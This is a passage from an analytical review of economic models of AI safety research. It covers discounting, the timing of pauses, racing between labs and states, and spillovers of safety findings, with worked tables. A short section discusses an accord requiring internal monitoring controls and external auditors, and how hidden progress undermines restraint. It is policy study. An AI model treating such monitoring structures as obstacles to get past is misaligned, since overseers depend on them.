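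Safety researchers may also learn faster from more capable models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in an essay Gan cites that they can achieve much more with current models than with those from a few years earlier. If so, a lab might do better by developing somewhat stronger models before pausing, especially if knowledge from weaker models soon becomes outdated. Gan tests this by modeling a 12-month pause in which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety research instead. In each version, the chance of catastrophe without a pause is 75 percent.

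| Safety yield during the takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start the pause | Chance of catastrophe: pause at month 0 | Pause at the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Delaying a pause helps noticeably only when research gets more productive and old knowledge also loses value. Even then, pausing at the start gives up only three percentage points. Pausing too late is worse than pausing too early, because the benefit of a pause eventually disappears. Bostrom's burst of progress could be much larger than the tripling that Gan tests, which would strengthen the case for a later pause. But *Technology Speed Limits* allows for harms that become harder to fix as a technology spreads, in which case safety work is most productive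 before the technology is widely used.

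## Discounting and the timing of safety research

Safety research costs money now, while much of its protection comes later. Discounting therefore matters more for a stock of safety knowledge than for a flow of protection such as monitoring. When a lab pays people to monitor a system this month, it gets the protection this month, so discounting shrinks the cost and the benefit by the same proportion and can't change which is larger.

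A research finding might cost $20 million and prevent $1 million of expected losses every year, forever. The present value of that protection is $1 million divided by the discount rate, which comes to $50 million at 2 percent, $20 million at 5 percent and $10 million at 10 percent. The finding is therefore worth more than it costs only at rates below 5 percent.

### The shadow value of safety knowledge

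Economists call the value of one more unit of a stock its shadow value, because the unit has no market price. For safety knowledge, it is the discounted hazard that the extra unit will remove. In Gan's hazard function, a small addition to S removes the same proportion of the hazard at every later moment, so

shadow value of S at time t = ∫ₜᵀ e^(−r(v−t)) × δ(v) dv

where T is the end of the dangerous period. Without discounting, Gan shows, this is simply the hazard still ahead.

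In a two-period example, the hazard is 0.05 now and 0.20 in the second period, 20 years later. For the same cost, a government can buy precautions that lower today's hazard by 0.01, or research that adds 0.1 to S in time for the second period. The research lowers the later hazard by about a tenth, or 0.02.

| Discount rate | Weight on the later hazard | Shadow value of S | Value of the research | Value of the precautions |
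|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.075 | 0.0075 | 0.010 |

The government should buy the research if the discount rate is 1 percent and the precautions if it is 5 percent. But if the world will be richer in 20 years, a catastrophe might then destroy twice as much. In that case the research is worth 0.015 even at a 5 percent rate, and is again the better choice.

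Discounting matters much less when the wait is short. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, protection a century from now counts for only 5 percent as much as protection today. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, discounting the hazard at the same rate would lower the initial shadow value only from 1.39 to 1.33. Whether the knowledge lasts matters more, as these undiscounted values from Gan's equations show.

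| Month of the full-speed takeoff | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow value if knowledge lasts | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Shadow value if half of early knowledge is lost by the end | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0 |

If safety knowledge lasts, an earlier finding is always worth more than a later one, though the value of a finding falls slowly with delay until the last few months. If half of the knowledge becomes outdated, a finding made a year into the takeoff is worth slightly more than one made at the start.

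### Impatience, survival and rivals

People may value later protection less because they are impatient, because they may not survive to use it, or because a rival may have won by then. If each reason can be expressed as a constant yearly rate, the rates can be added together. With impatience of 3 percent a year, a finding that prevents $1 million of losses every year is worth $33 million. Adding a catastrophe hazard of 1 percent a year lowers this to $25 million. If a rival also has a 20 percent yearly rate of winning and driving the lab out of business, the finding is worth only $4.2 million to the lab.

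That last drop is a private loss, because society still benefits from the finding if the winner uses it. The lab in this example therefore values its research at a sixth of what society does. In Gan's allocation model, a regulator chooses for a single lab, and a deadline represents the pressure from rivals. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late. The deadline limits how long the lab can spend learning but does not discount later protection.

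If humanity faces two dangerous decades and has a 50 percent chance of surviving each, it has a 25 percent chance of surviving both. Halving the hazard rate in either decade raises that chance to 35 percent. Someone who cares only about long-run survival should therefore value protection in the second decade as highly as protection in the first. The risk that humanity dies out before the second decade is a reason to favour early protection only for someone who also values the years lived during those decades.

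Aschenbrenner cites financial data that imply a rate of impatience of 2 to 5 percent a year, and a well-known climate model that uses 1.5 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the discount rate ρ also include natural extinction risks that nobody can prevent, but they cite an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year for these, so almost all of their ρ reflects impatience.

### Growth and patience

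In Aschenbrenner's 2019 model, even a very impatient planner eventually shifts people into safety if the utility curvature γ is above 1 and the scale effect is moderately harmful. A high discount rate lowers the value of the future, but continued growth eventually offsets this.

The discount rate does not even appear in Aschenbrenner's formula for how fast the hazard falls in the long run. It does affect how many people do research:

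long-run share of scientists = αλg_S / [ρ + (γ − 1)g_c + (1 − φ + αλ)g_S]

Here g_S is the growth rate of safety ideas and g_c is the growth rate of consumption per person. An illustrative case sets α and λ to 1, φ to 0 and population growth to 1 percent, and takes its other values from the simulation. The share of people who are scientists is then 32 percent at a discount rate of 1 percent and 14 percent at a rate of 5 percent. The hazard falls by 0.11 percent a year in both cases. A higher discount rate does not change the direction of the shift, but it means a smaller share of people add to the stock of ideas.

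People who worry about the distant future often try to persuade others to discount it less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a permanently higher level of technology affects safety much as a lower discount rate does. Once their planner has begun making sacrifices, the fraction of potential consumption that society keeps is proportional to

(A^(a+γ−1) × v)^(−1/(b+γ−1))

where v is the value of the future in units of utility. When γ is above 1, v has an upper limit of 1/(ρ(γ − 1)), so halving ρ doubles the limit. With the values from their simulation, doubling v leads to the same sacrifices as raising technology by 59 percent, which takes 23 years at 2 percent growth.

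The similarity is weaker for the hazard, because more advanced technology also adds danger. Long after the turning point, when v is near its limit, halving the discount rate would cut the hazard by 43 percent, while raising technology by 59 percent would cut it by only 9 percent. Technology would have to become 16 times as advanced to match that 43 percent cut, which would take almost 140 years.

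### Early or late

As wealth grows in these models, the planner gives safety a larger share of society's effort. Gan finds the opposite pattern within an AI takeoff, where the ratio of a lab's safety compute to its customer compute should be highest at the start. In the baseline, this ratio should fall by at least 10.5 percent a month as long as neither share is at a limit.

The ratio falls because the remaining hazard shrinks, and because a given share of compute does more for customers as total compute grows and models improve. Only discounting raises the ratio, because Gan discounts customer services but not the hazard. This effect is very weak at 3 percent a year, since the discount rate would have to be about 69 percent a year to offset the growth of compute alone.

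The ratio can fall without safety effort shrinking. Total compute grows by 12 percent a month, so if customers keep using a constant share of it, safety compute stays almost unchanged when the ratio falls by 10.5 percent a month.

Front-loading safety research helps considerably in this scenario. A constant safety share of about 15 percent, taken from customer services, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 58 percent. Gan's front-loaded plan lowers it to 51 percent for the same total loss of customer services.

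Gan gives three reasons for the difference from the growth models:

- Gan's limit on lost customer services gives a unit of service the same weight at every date. In the growth models, the weight on extra consumption falls as people get richer.
- The danger ends with the takeoff, so the hazard still ahead falls to zero. In the growth models, there is always a future to protect.
- Learning depends on the share of compute that safety gets, not the amount, while customers get more from the same share as total compute grows.

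Changing only one of the last two assumptions would not reverse the result. If some danger continued after the takeoff, the ratio would fall more slowly. If extra compute helped safety research as much as it helps customers, the ratio would still fall by at least 2 percent a month at first, because better models make customer compute more valuable. The ratio would rise at some point only if safety research became more than three times as productive during the takeoff. The first assumption matters more, because the ratio could rise or fall under the growth models' view of consumption. Even so, a society could sensibly raise its safety spending over centuries while spending most of its safety budget for an AI takeoff early.

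*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) considers several effects that these models mostly leave out. Nearsightedness favours later work, because people understand a danger better when it is close. Other effects favour an early start, which lets researchers set a field's course before it becomes hard to change, improve their own skills and methods, and recruit people who will do more work later. Some work also has serial depth, meaning that one step must finish before the next can begin. If a safety method needs ten successive one-year steps, hiring ten times as many people in the final year will not produce it.

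Aschenbrenner's equation for new ideas includes a kind of self-improvement. If φ is positive, a safety idea speeds up later research. This raises the idea's shadow value as much as lowering the discount rate by φ times the growth rate of the stock of ideas would. If φ is 0.5 and the stock grows by 2 percent a year, the effect equals a cut of one percentage point in the discount rate. Gan's version, in which knowledge becomes outdated, captures part of what Ord means by nearsightedness.

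Ord recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more direct research on specific risks after that. That decade is over, so on Ord's schedule direct research should now get a larger share. But the right schedule depends on when the danger arrives. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work. If AI is equally likely to arrive in two years or in fifteen, a five-year project has a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. But if AI arrives in fifteen years, a field that funded only two-year projects would have wasted most of that time.

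### How much spending the models support

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a single moment of danger ten years from now. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, discounts at about 1 percent a year and gives no weight to future generations. Protection depends on total spending over the decade, so it accumulates.

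The model's best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year to lower the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Jones also runs the model 10 million times with different inputs, and the best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

These shares look too high for Jones's own inputs. With GDP at $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a third of a percentage point of risk is worth only about $33,000. The calculation seems to compare one year of lost consumption, instead of ten, with the value of a person's remaining life.

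If all ten years count, the baseline justifies no spending, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. A 5 percent risk would justify spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk would justify the original 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk from AI were 5 or 10 percent, so there is still a case for very large spending if those estimates are about right. Discounting matters less over a single decade. Raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 percent would lower the 15.8 percent to about 11 percent.

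In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much consumption a planner would give up in every future year to eliminate extinction risk from AI. The table shows their results for γ = 1 and an economy that grows by 30 percent a year.

| Danger removed | Discount rate 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of immediate extinction | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| Certain extinction in 100 years | almost 100% | 92% | 27% |
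| 1% chance of immediate extinction, and 1% chance in 50 years | 52% | 25% | 18% |

The discount rate matters most when the danger is distant. At 5 percent, the planner would pay three times as much to avoid a 10 percent risk of extinction today as to avoid certain extinction in a century.

Such sacrifices are less extreme than they sound, because the economy grows so fast. Giving up 87 percent of consumption forever is equivalent to running about seven years behind the original growth path. The percentages are the most the planner would give up for perfect safety. They do not measure how much safety research could achieve, and Jones's model is at least an attempt to include that.

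The results also depend on how much a year of life is worth. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they would need for life to be barely worth living. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth more than 400 times annual consumption, compared with about four times in the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. At a 3 percent discount rate, *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent risk of immediate extinction in exchange for 30 percent growth. Using the lower value of life in the same equations raises that limit to about 21 percent. The limit for γ = 1.5 is therefore of little use as a guide to acceptable risk until people agree on the value of a year of life.

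## Whether rivals race less as safety knowledge grows

A safety finding can change how fast rivals develop AI as well as how much danger they face. If the finding lets developers work safely at almost full speed, they lose little by holding back to that speed. But if it makes reckless development less dangerous, it weakens their main reason to hold back. Models of competition include both effects, so some predict that rivals slow down as safety knowledge grows and others predict that they speed up.

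### Two firms and a rising threshold

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) while the safety threshold rises at speed g. Both face a hazard whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, each firm earns

profit = exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

A firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

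Suppose both firms start exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed g and never face any hazard. Their profits grow at rate g(α − β), so with a discount rate r, each firm's future profits are worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

years of current profit. If both race instead, profits grow faster, at rate α − β, but a hazard λ may end them. Future profits are then worth

1 / [r + λ − (α − β)]

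Pacing is at least as good for both firms when the second denominator is at least as large as the first, which means

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the extra profit growth from racing, and the left side is its danger. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, λ is replaced by the "effective hazard" λ_eff, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

When the effective hazard is below this limit, pacing cannot last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does.

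A higher limit, (1 − g)α, determines whether racing can last. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that always races. By staying at the threshold for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up its growth advantage, (1 − g)α. The rival does not slow down in return, so the leader gets no benefit through β. When λ is above this limit, the leader still does better by slowing down, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

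The table applies these formulas to an invented case with α = 0.4, β = 0.2, a discount rate of 25 percent a year and a constant hazard of 12 percent a year above the threshold.

| Safety speed, g | Lower limit | Upper limit | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 30% | 5.0 years of profit | 5.9 | Racing only |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 6.7 | 5.9 | Racing or pacing |
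| 0.75 | 5% | 10% | 10.0 | 5.9 | Pacing only |

Faster safety progress therefore favours pacing, mainly because careful firms need to slow down less. In the bottom row, they develop at three quarters of full speed.

In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing too.

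Greater patience also favours pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms care more about the dangerous later years of a race. If the hazard is constant, as in the table, patience does not affect the limits.

Whether firms pace also depends on where they start, because firms that start above the threshold remain in danger while they pause to let safety catch up. In the middle row, a pause is worthwhile only if it would last less than about seven months. In the bottom row, firms would accept a pause of more than two years. Safety research done before a race begins can therefore determine whether the firms pace at all.

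### Safer systems or a higher threshold

Fudenberg and Koh also find that a higher hazard favours pacing. Safety research that lowers the hazard can therefore make a disaster more likely. In the middle row of the table, suppose researchers cut the hazard above the threshold from 12 to 8 percent a year but do not change the threshold's speed. The hazard is now below the lower limit, so racing is the only equilibrium. If the firms had been pacing, their chance of a disaster over the next ten years would rise from zero to 55 percent.

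Research that lets firms safely advance faster thus encourages restraint, while research that makes unsafe development less deadly can undermine it. A real finding may have both effects. For example, a better way to detect deception could make more powerful systems safe to build and also reduce the harm from systems that are still unsafe.

Racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. At a safety speed of 0.99, a racing firm needs 100 years to get one unit above the threshold. If the hazard grows in proportion to that distance, racing adds very little danger, but slowing down to the threshold's speed also changes the firm's growth very little. Both effects shrink in proportion to 1 − g, so neither necessarily wins. In the limit, racing remains an equilibrium if each unit of distance adds no more than

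α × (r − α + β)

to the yearly hazard. In the invented case, this is 2 percentage points per unit.

Suppose each unit adds 1.5 points. At a safety speed of 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium, and ten years of racing carry a 31 percent chance of disaster. At 0.99, pacing is also an equilibrium. If the firms still race, the ten-year chance of disaster is below 1 percent, so there is much less reason to worry about racing.

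### Hidden progress

Restraint is harder if each firm can hide its newest systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a system and deploying it. Rivals see the system only at deployment, when it also starts to generate profit and risk. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival can respond.

When the hazard is between the two limits, the firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either stops pacing. The threat works only if the lag is short enough. In the middle row of the table, the maximum lag is about 17 months. If the hazard were 11 percent instead of 12, the maximum would be about eight months. With any lag, joint racing is also an equilibrium, even when the hazard is high.

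Firms could therefore gain by letting outsiders see their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Rivals would then learn sooner if a firm broke away, so the firm would gain less by doing so.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies the same problem between two countries that have paused AI development. A pause is sustainable if the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. But each country's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater could reach the frozen frontier more quickly the longer the pause lasts. The country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later.

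In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to extra safety research and can verify that the other is doing it, cooperation lasts 25.5 months, because the research makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive. Halving the cost of monitoring helps even more, extending cooperation to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout.

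### The racing hurdle

In Gan's model, three competing labs each choose one constant share of compute for capability research, so a lab cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish its speed. Each lab weighs the danger of speed against the chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership. A lab slows down only if another month of delay removes enough cumulative hazard, and Gan calls the required amount a hurdle.

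The hurdle depends on five quantities. There are N labs, and each discounts the future at a monthly rate r. A surviving lab is worth B, and the winner also gets a prize Π. The prize is a share π = Π/(Π + NB) of the industry's total value. κ measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds.

Suppose all labs are level and one of them delays its arrival by a month.

- It loses a fraction r of its expected payoff through discounting.
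- Its chance of winning falls by κ(N − 1)/N², which costs it a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff.
- The cumulative hazard falls by only V/N, where V is the value of a month, because the lab's own research causes one Nth of the danger.

The lab is indifferent when the benefit equals the two costs:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives the racing hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The baseline has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting raises the loss to 2.75 percent. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, the hurdle is three times that, or about 8.3 percent a month.

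A rule that slows every lab equally does not change each lab's odds of winning. The industry as a whole also counts the full hazard, so its hurdle is just r, or 0.25 percent a month. The table shows the effects of this difference and of removing only one of the two distortions.

| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
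| Labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs compete, but each counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan chose κ to make the labs race at the assumed speed, so the 8.3 percent is not a measurement. The calculation does show that ordinary impatience could not make labs race so fast when delay removes so much danger. If the danger is smaller, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the fitted hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month. Competition for the prize then explains less than half of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the distortions.

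The hurdle rises with the number of labs. With two labs, the hurdle is 5.0 percent, each lab puts 11 percent of its compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four labs, the hurdle is 10.6 percent, the labs race as fast as the model allows, and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in their static model. According to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of them work, each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. But limiting firms' computing power does not always help, because with only a few firms, extra resources may lead them to spend more on safety as well as on capabilities.

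The two models differ in how much one careful firm can achieve. According to the UChicago Harris summary, if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's baseline, rivals slow down only partly. If one lab almost stops capability research, the others cut their share from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. If the prize were smaller, rivals could even speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

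### Why safer technology can speed up a race

The productivity of safety research affects the value of a month but not the racing hurdle. If better research leaves so little danger that this value falls below the hurdle, the labs speed up until the value rises again.

This explains the rebound in Gan's model, where faster development cancels part of the benefit of better safety research. In the earlier example, safety research became 25 percent more productive, and the table extends this to a wider range.

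| Productivity of safety research, compared with baseline | Risk if labs kept the 50% capability share | Capability share labs choose | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research is more productive than the baseline, the rebound cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. Labs also race at the highest possible speed when safety research is unproductive, because waiting achieves too little. They are most restrained when its productivity is intermediate.

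Some acceleration is sensible, since even under a common rule, making safety research 25 percent more productive raises the capability share from 0.06 to 0.22 percent while the risk still falls. The race is a problem because labs in it start from a hurdle 33 times as high.

The rebound can be larger than the original gain. Stafford and colleagues describe this kind of risk compensation in a preliminary draft from 2022. In their model, two rival states can use a risky technology, and a state that fully understands it can use it without any danger. Until then, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker but safer version, or wait to learn more.

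In one example, one state has a lead and enmity is low, so losing is only 30 percent as bad for each state as a disaster. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and use a weaker version only if the state behind catches up. If the chance is below about 17 percent, both use the most powerful version immediately.

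In the model, a safety improvement that lowers this danger from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster by the end of the race from about 4 to about 17 percent. A much larger improvement would help, because the states are already using the most powerful version and cannot become more reckless.

Higher enmity makes it more likely that a safety improvement reduces risk. Bitter rivals may already be using the most dangerous version, so making that version safer does not tempt them to take more risk. Enmity is still harmful overall, because it gives states a stronger reason to take risks.

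The danger also depends on how far behind a state is. A state that is far behind may give up, while one that is slightly behind may gamble on a dangerous technology because it can't win any other way. When enmity is high, letting such a state catch up can reduce the danger. The exact jumps depend on there being only a few versions to choose from, and on Stafford and colleagues' choice to study the lowest-risk equilibrium. With many versions, the increase might be more gradual.

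A similar rebound appears in Currie's model, from an unfinished draft of a bachelor's thesis. Two teams choose how much AI to use, and more use brings both wealth and danger. Teams stop racing once they are rich enough, so the leader uses just enough AI to make its rival too rich to want to risk its life for a larger share. Accumulated safety knowledge does not affect the decision.

The racers may stop much too late. In one example, they use about 140 units of AI when 40 would be best, which gives them a 25 percent chance of survival instead of 67 percent. If safety research halved the danger of each unit, the same formulas imply that they would use about 340 units and their chance of survival would fall to 18 percent. Currie doubts that this wealth effect would be the main source of restraint in a real race, and expects the growing danger of each further step to matter more. The draft contains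 placeholders and unfinished explanations, so it is better read as an illustration of a possible mechanism than as established theory.

### The temptation to deploy first

Even if two developers have learned a great deal about safety, each may deploy too early for fear that the other is about to. Tan models this decision for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. The system is safe with probability p, which rises as safety research continues. If it is safe, it is worth V, and in the simplest case the first developer gets all of this. Deployment costs I, and an unsafe system costs each developer D. The payoffs are

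first developer: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second developer: −(1 − p)D

The harm from a catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better whenever V is above I/p, however bad a catastrophe would be. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases where developers rush to deploy even though the first to do so expects a net loss.

The table shows the value that AGI must reach under three standards, with I = 10 and D = 100.

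| Chance that the system is safe | Going first beats going second | First developer expects a gain | Both together expect a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 15.8 | 21.1 |

Safety knowledge lowers the value at which the developers rush to deploy, so it can lead them to deploy earlier. But it lowers the other two thresholds much faster. When deployment has a 95 percent chance of being safe, few of the deployments that tempt a developer are still bad for both developers.

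The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one developer waits, the other immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. Suppose AGI is worth 100 and has a 50 percent chance of being safe. The first developer expects to lose 10 and the second expects to lose 50, but if neither deploys, neither loses anything. A developer that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too, because of the size of the catastrophe. Tan's result describes a panic in which each side is sure the other will act, so it does not show that shared danger can never deter a race.

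Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice to enter a race, whereas a developer already in one must assume that its rival is accelerating. The disagreement is largely about whether rivals can still persuade each other that they will wait. The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model reason like Tan's developers. UChicago Harris explains that these firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because staying out would not protect them from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

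Differences in safety knowledge can make developers rush more. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has only 70 percent, deploying first seems to prevent a more dangerous launch. With the numbers above, this belief lowers the developer's threshold from 12.5 to zero. Both developers may believe their own system is the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

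Tan proposes either making developers liable for unsafe deployment or having them share the prize. At a 50 percent chance of safety, the second developer's share would have to be about 45 percent to remove the incentive to deploy too early. At an 80 percent chance, it would still have to be 40 percent. Better safety knowledge therefore reduces the required share only slightly.

### How racing slows safety research

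The race may also affect safety knowledge. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it.

In Gan's baseline, labs that move at the racing speed finish the takeoff with 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which removes 79 percent of the hazard from the final system. Under the common rule, they would have about 5.9 units at the same level of capability, which would remove more than 99 percent.

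Competition may also take people and computing power away from safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to a report that OpenAI did not give its former Superalignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. One case can't establish that competition was the cause, but it shows how easily a lab can neglect a long-term commitment to safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes some safety research less useful, because much of it tests whether a system is dangerous, and a lab gains little from the answer if it feels unable to stop.

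The main objection is that a slower race would also delay the stronger models that help safety researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many dangers also need laws, treaties and institutional changes, which more capable AI may do little to speed up. This reply is convincing for those dangers, but the objection is stronger for technical safety research, where the answer depends on how much researchers can still learn from current systems.

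Racing may become self-sustaining if it does slow safety research. In the invented two-firm case above, racing is not an equilibrium when the threshold rises at a speed of 0.75. Suppose a temporary race draws so many researchers away from safety that the speed falls to 0.25, and the field takes years to rebuild. Racing is then the only equilibrium until the field recovers. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out this feedback because it holds the safety speed fixed.

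### The White House accord

These results bear on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, the accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
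- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that growing safety knowledge will not slow the race, because it changes neither the prize for arriving first nor the share of the danger that each lab takes into account. The racing hurdle therefore stays at 8.3 percent a month. A voluntary promise to go slowly would face the same problem, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

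The accord could still reduce risk by getting labs to do more safety work. Suppose it led every lab to raise the share of its compute used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, although the accord's text does not require this. If the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to roughly 46 percent. In Gan's model, the labs respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research, and the chance falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent.

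This is a reasonable warning against treating audits as a limit on speed, but it may understate what audits can do. Gan's model has no auditor who might find a dangerous fault and persuade a lab to delay a release, and its labs cannot change course when they learn something about a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, reliable information about hidden systems can make restraint possible. The accord's auditors might provide such information, but the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results. Making the four layers legally binding would not change that unless the law also required disclosure, and each lab would still be free to choose its own speed.

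## Who benefits from safety research: spillovers between rivals and into capabilities

When an auditor finds a fault in one lab's model, other labs may have the same fault in theirs. If the first lab publishes the result, its rivals benefit without paying for the audit. Economists call this a spillover. Four kinds matter for safety knowledge:

- Safety findings reach rivals, as when one lab publishes a test for deception and others adopt it.
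- Capability findings reach rivals, as when a published training method lets a lagging lab catch up.
- Safety work advances capabilities, as when a way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful.
- Capability work helps safety research, as when a stronger model finds software flaws that weaker models missed.

### Two labs and one stock of safety knowledge

Suppose two labs are each worth $1 billion. Each has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would destroy it, and a stock S of safety knowledge multiplies that chance by exp(−S). A unit of knowledge costs $20 million to produce. All findings are public, so S is the sum of what the two labs produce.

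Knowledge lowers a lab's own expected loss at a rate of $100 million × exp(−S) per unit. The lab stops paying for research when this rate falls to $20 million, at S = 1.61. Each lab then has a 2 percent chance of an accident. If the labs decided together, they would count both losses and continue until $200 million × exp(−S) equals $20 million, at S = 2.30. Each lab would then have a 1 percent chance of an accident.

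The example doesn't determine how the labs divide the research, and one lab could do all of it. Public funding may not help much. If a government produced one unit of safety knowledge and published it, the labs would together cut their own research by one unit, and the total would stay at 1.61. The government would have to produce more than 1.61 units to make anyone safer. This result depends on public research being a perfect substitute for the labs' own.

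The table shows how the outcome changes with secrecy, shared danger and competition for customers. Each cell gives the chance of an accident at each lab and the two labs' total spending on safety research.

| | Secret findings | Public findings | Public findings, labs decide together |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident destroys only the lab responsible | 2%, $64m | 2%, $32m | 1%, $46m |
| An accident at either lab destroys both | 2%, $64m | 1%, $46m | 0.5%, $60m |
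| An accident destroys only the lab responsible, and safety wins customers | 1%, $92m | 2%, $32m | 1%, $46m |

In the top row, publication halves the cost of safety but makes neither lab safer, because each lab cuts its own research by as much as it receives from the other.

If an accident at either lab destroys both, a public finding protects each lab from its own accidents and its rival's, so the labs do more research. They still do too little, because each ignores the benefit to the other. Shared danger also gives a lab a reason to publish. Suppose the labs have kept different findings secret and each has a 2 percent chance of an accident. If one lab gave its findings to the other, the other's chance would fall to 0.4 percent, which is worth $16 million to the lab that shared them.

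In the bottom row, a lab earns an extra $10 million for every unit by which its safety knowledge exceeds its rival's. When findings are secret, both labs do more research to win customers, but neither ends up ahead. Publication removes this motive. If an accident at either lab would destroy both, publishing everything would save a lab $9 million in expected losses but cost it $23 million in sales. Helping its rival would benefit the lab only if the rival's chance of an accident was above 1 percent.

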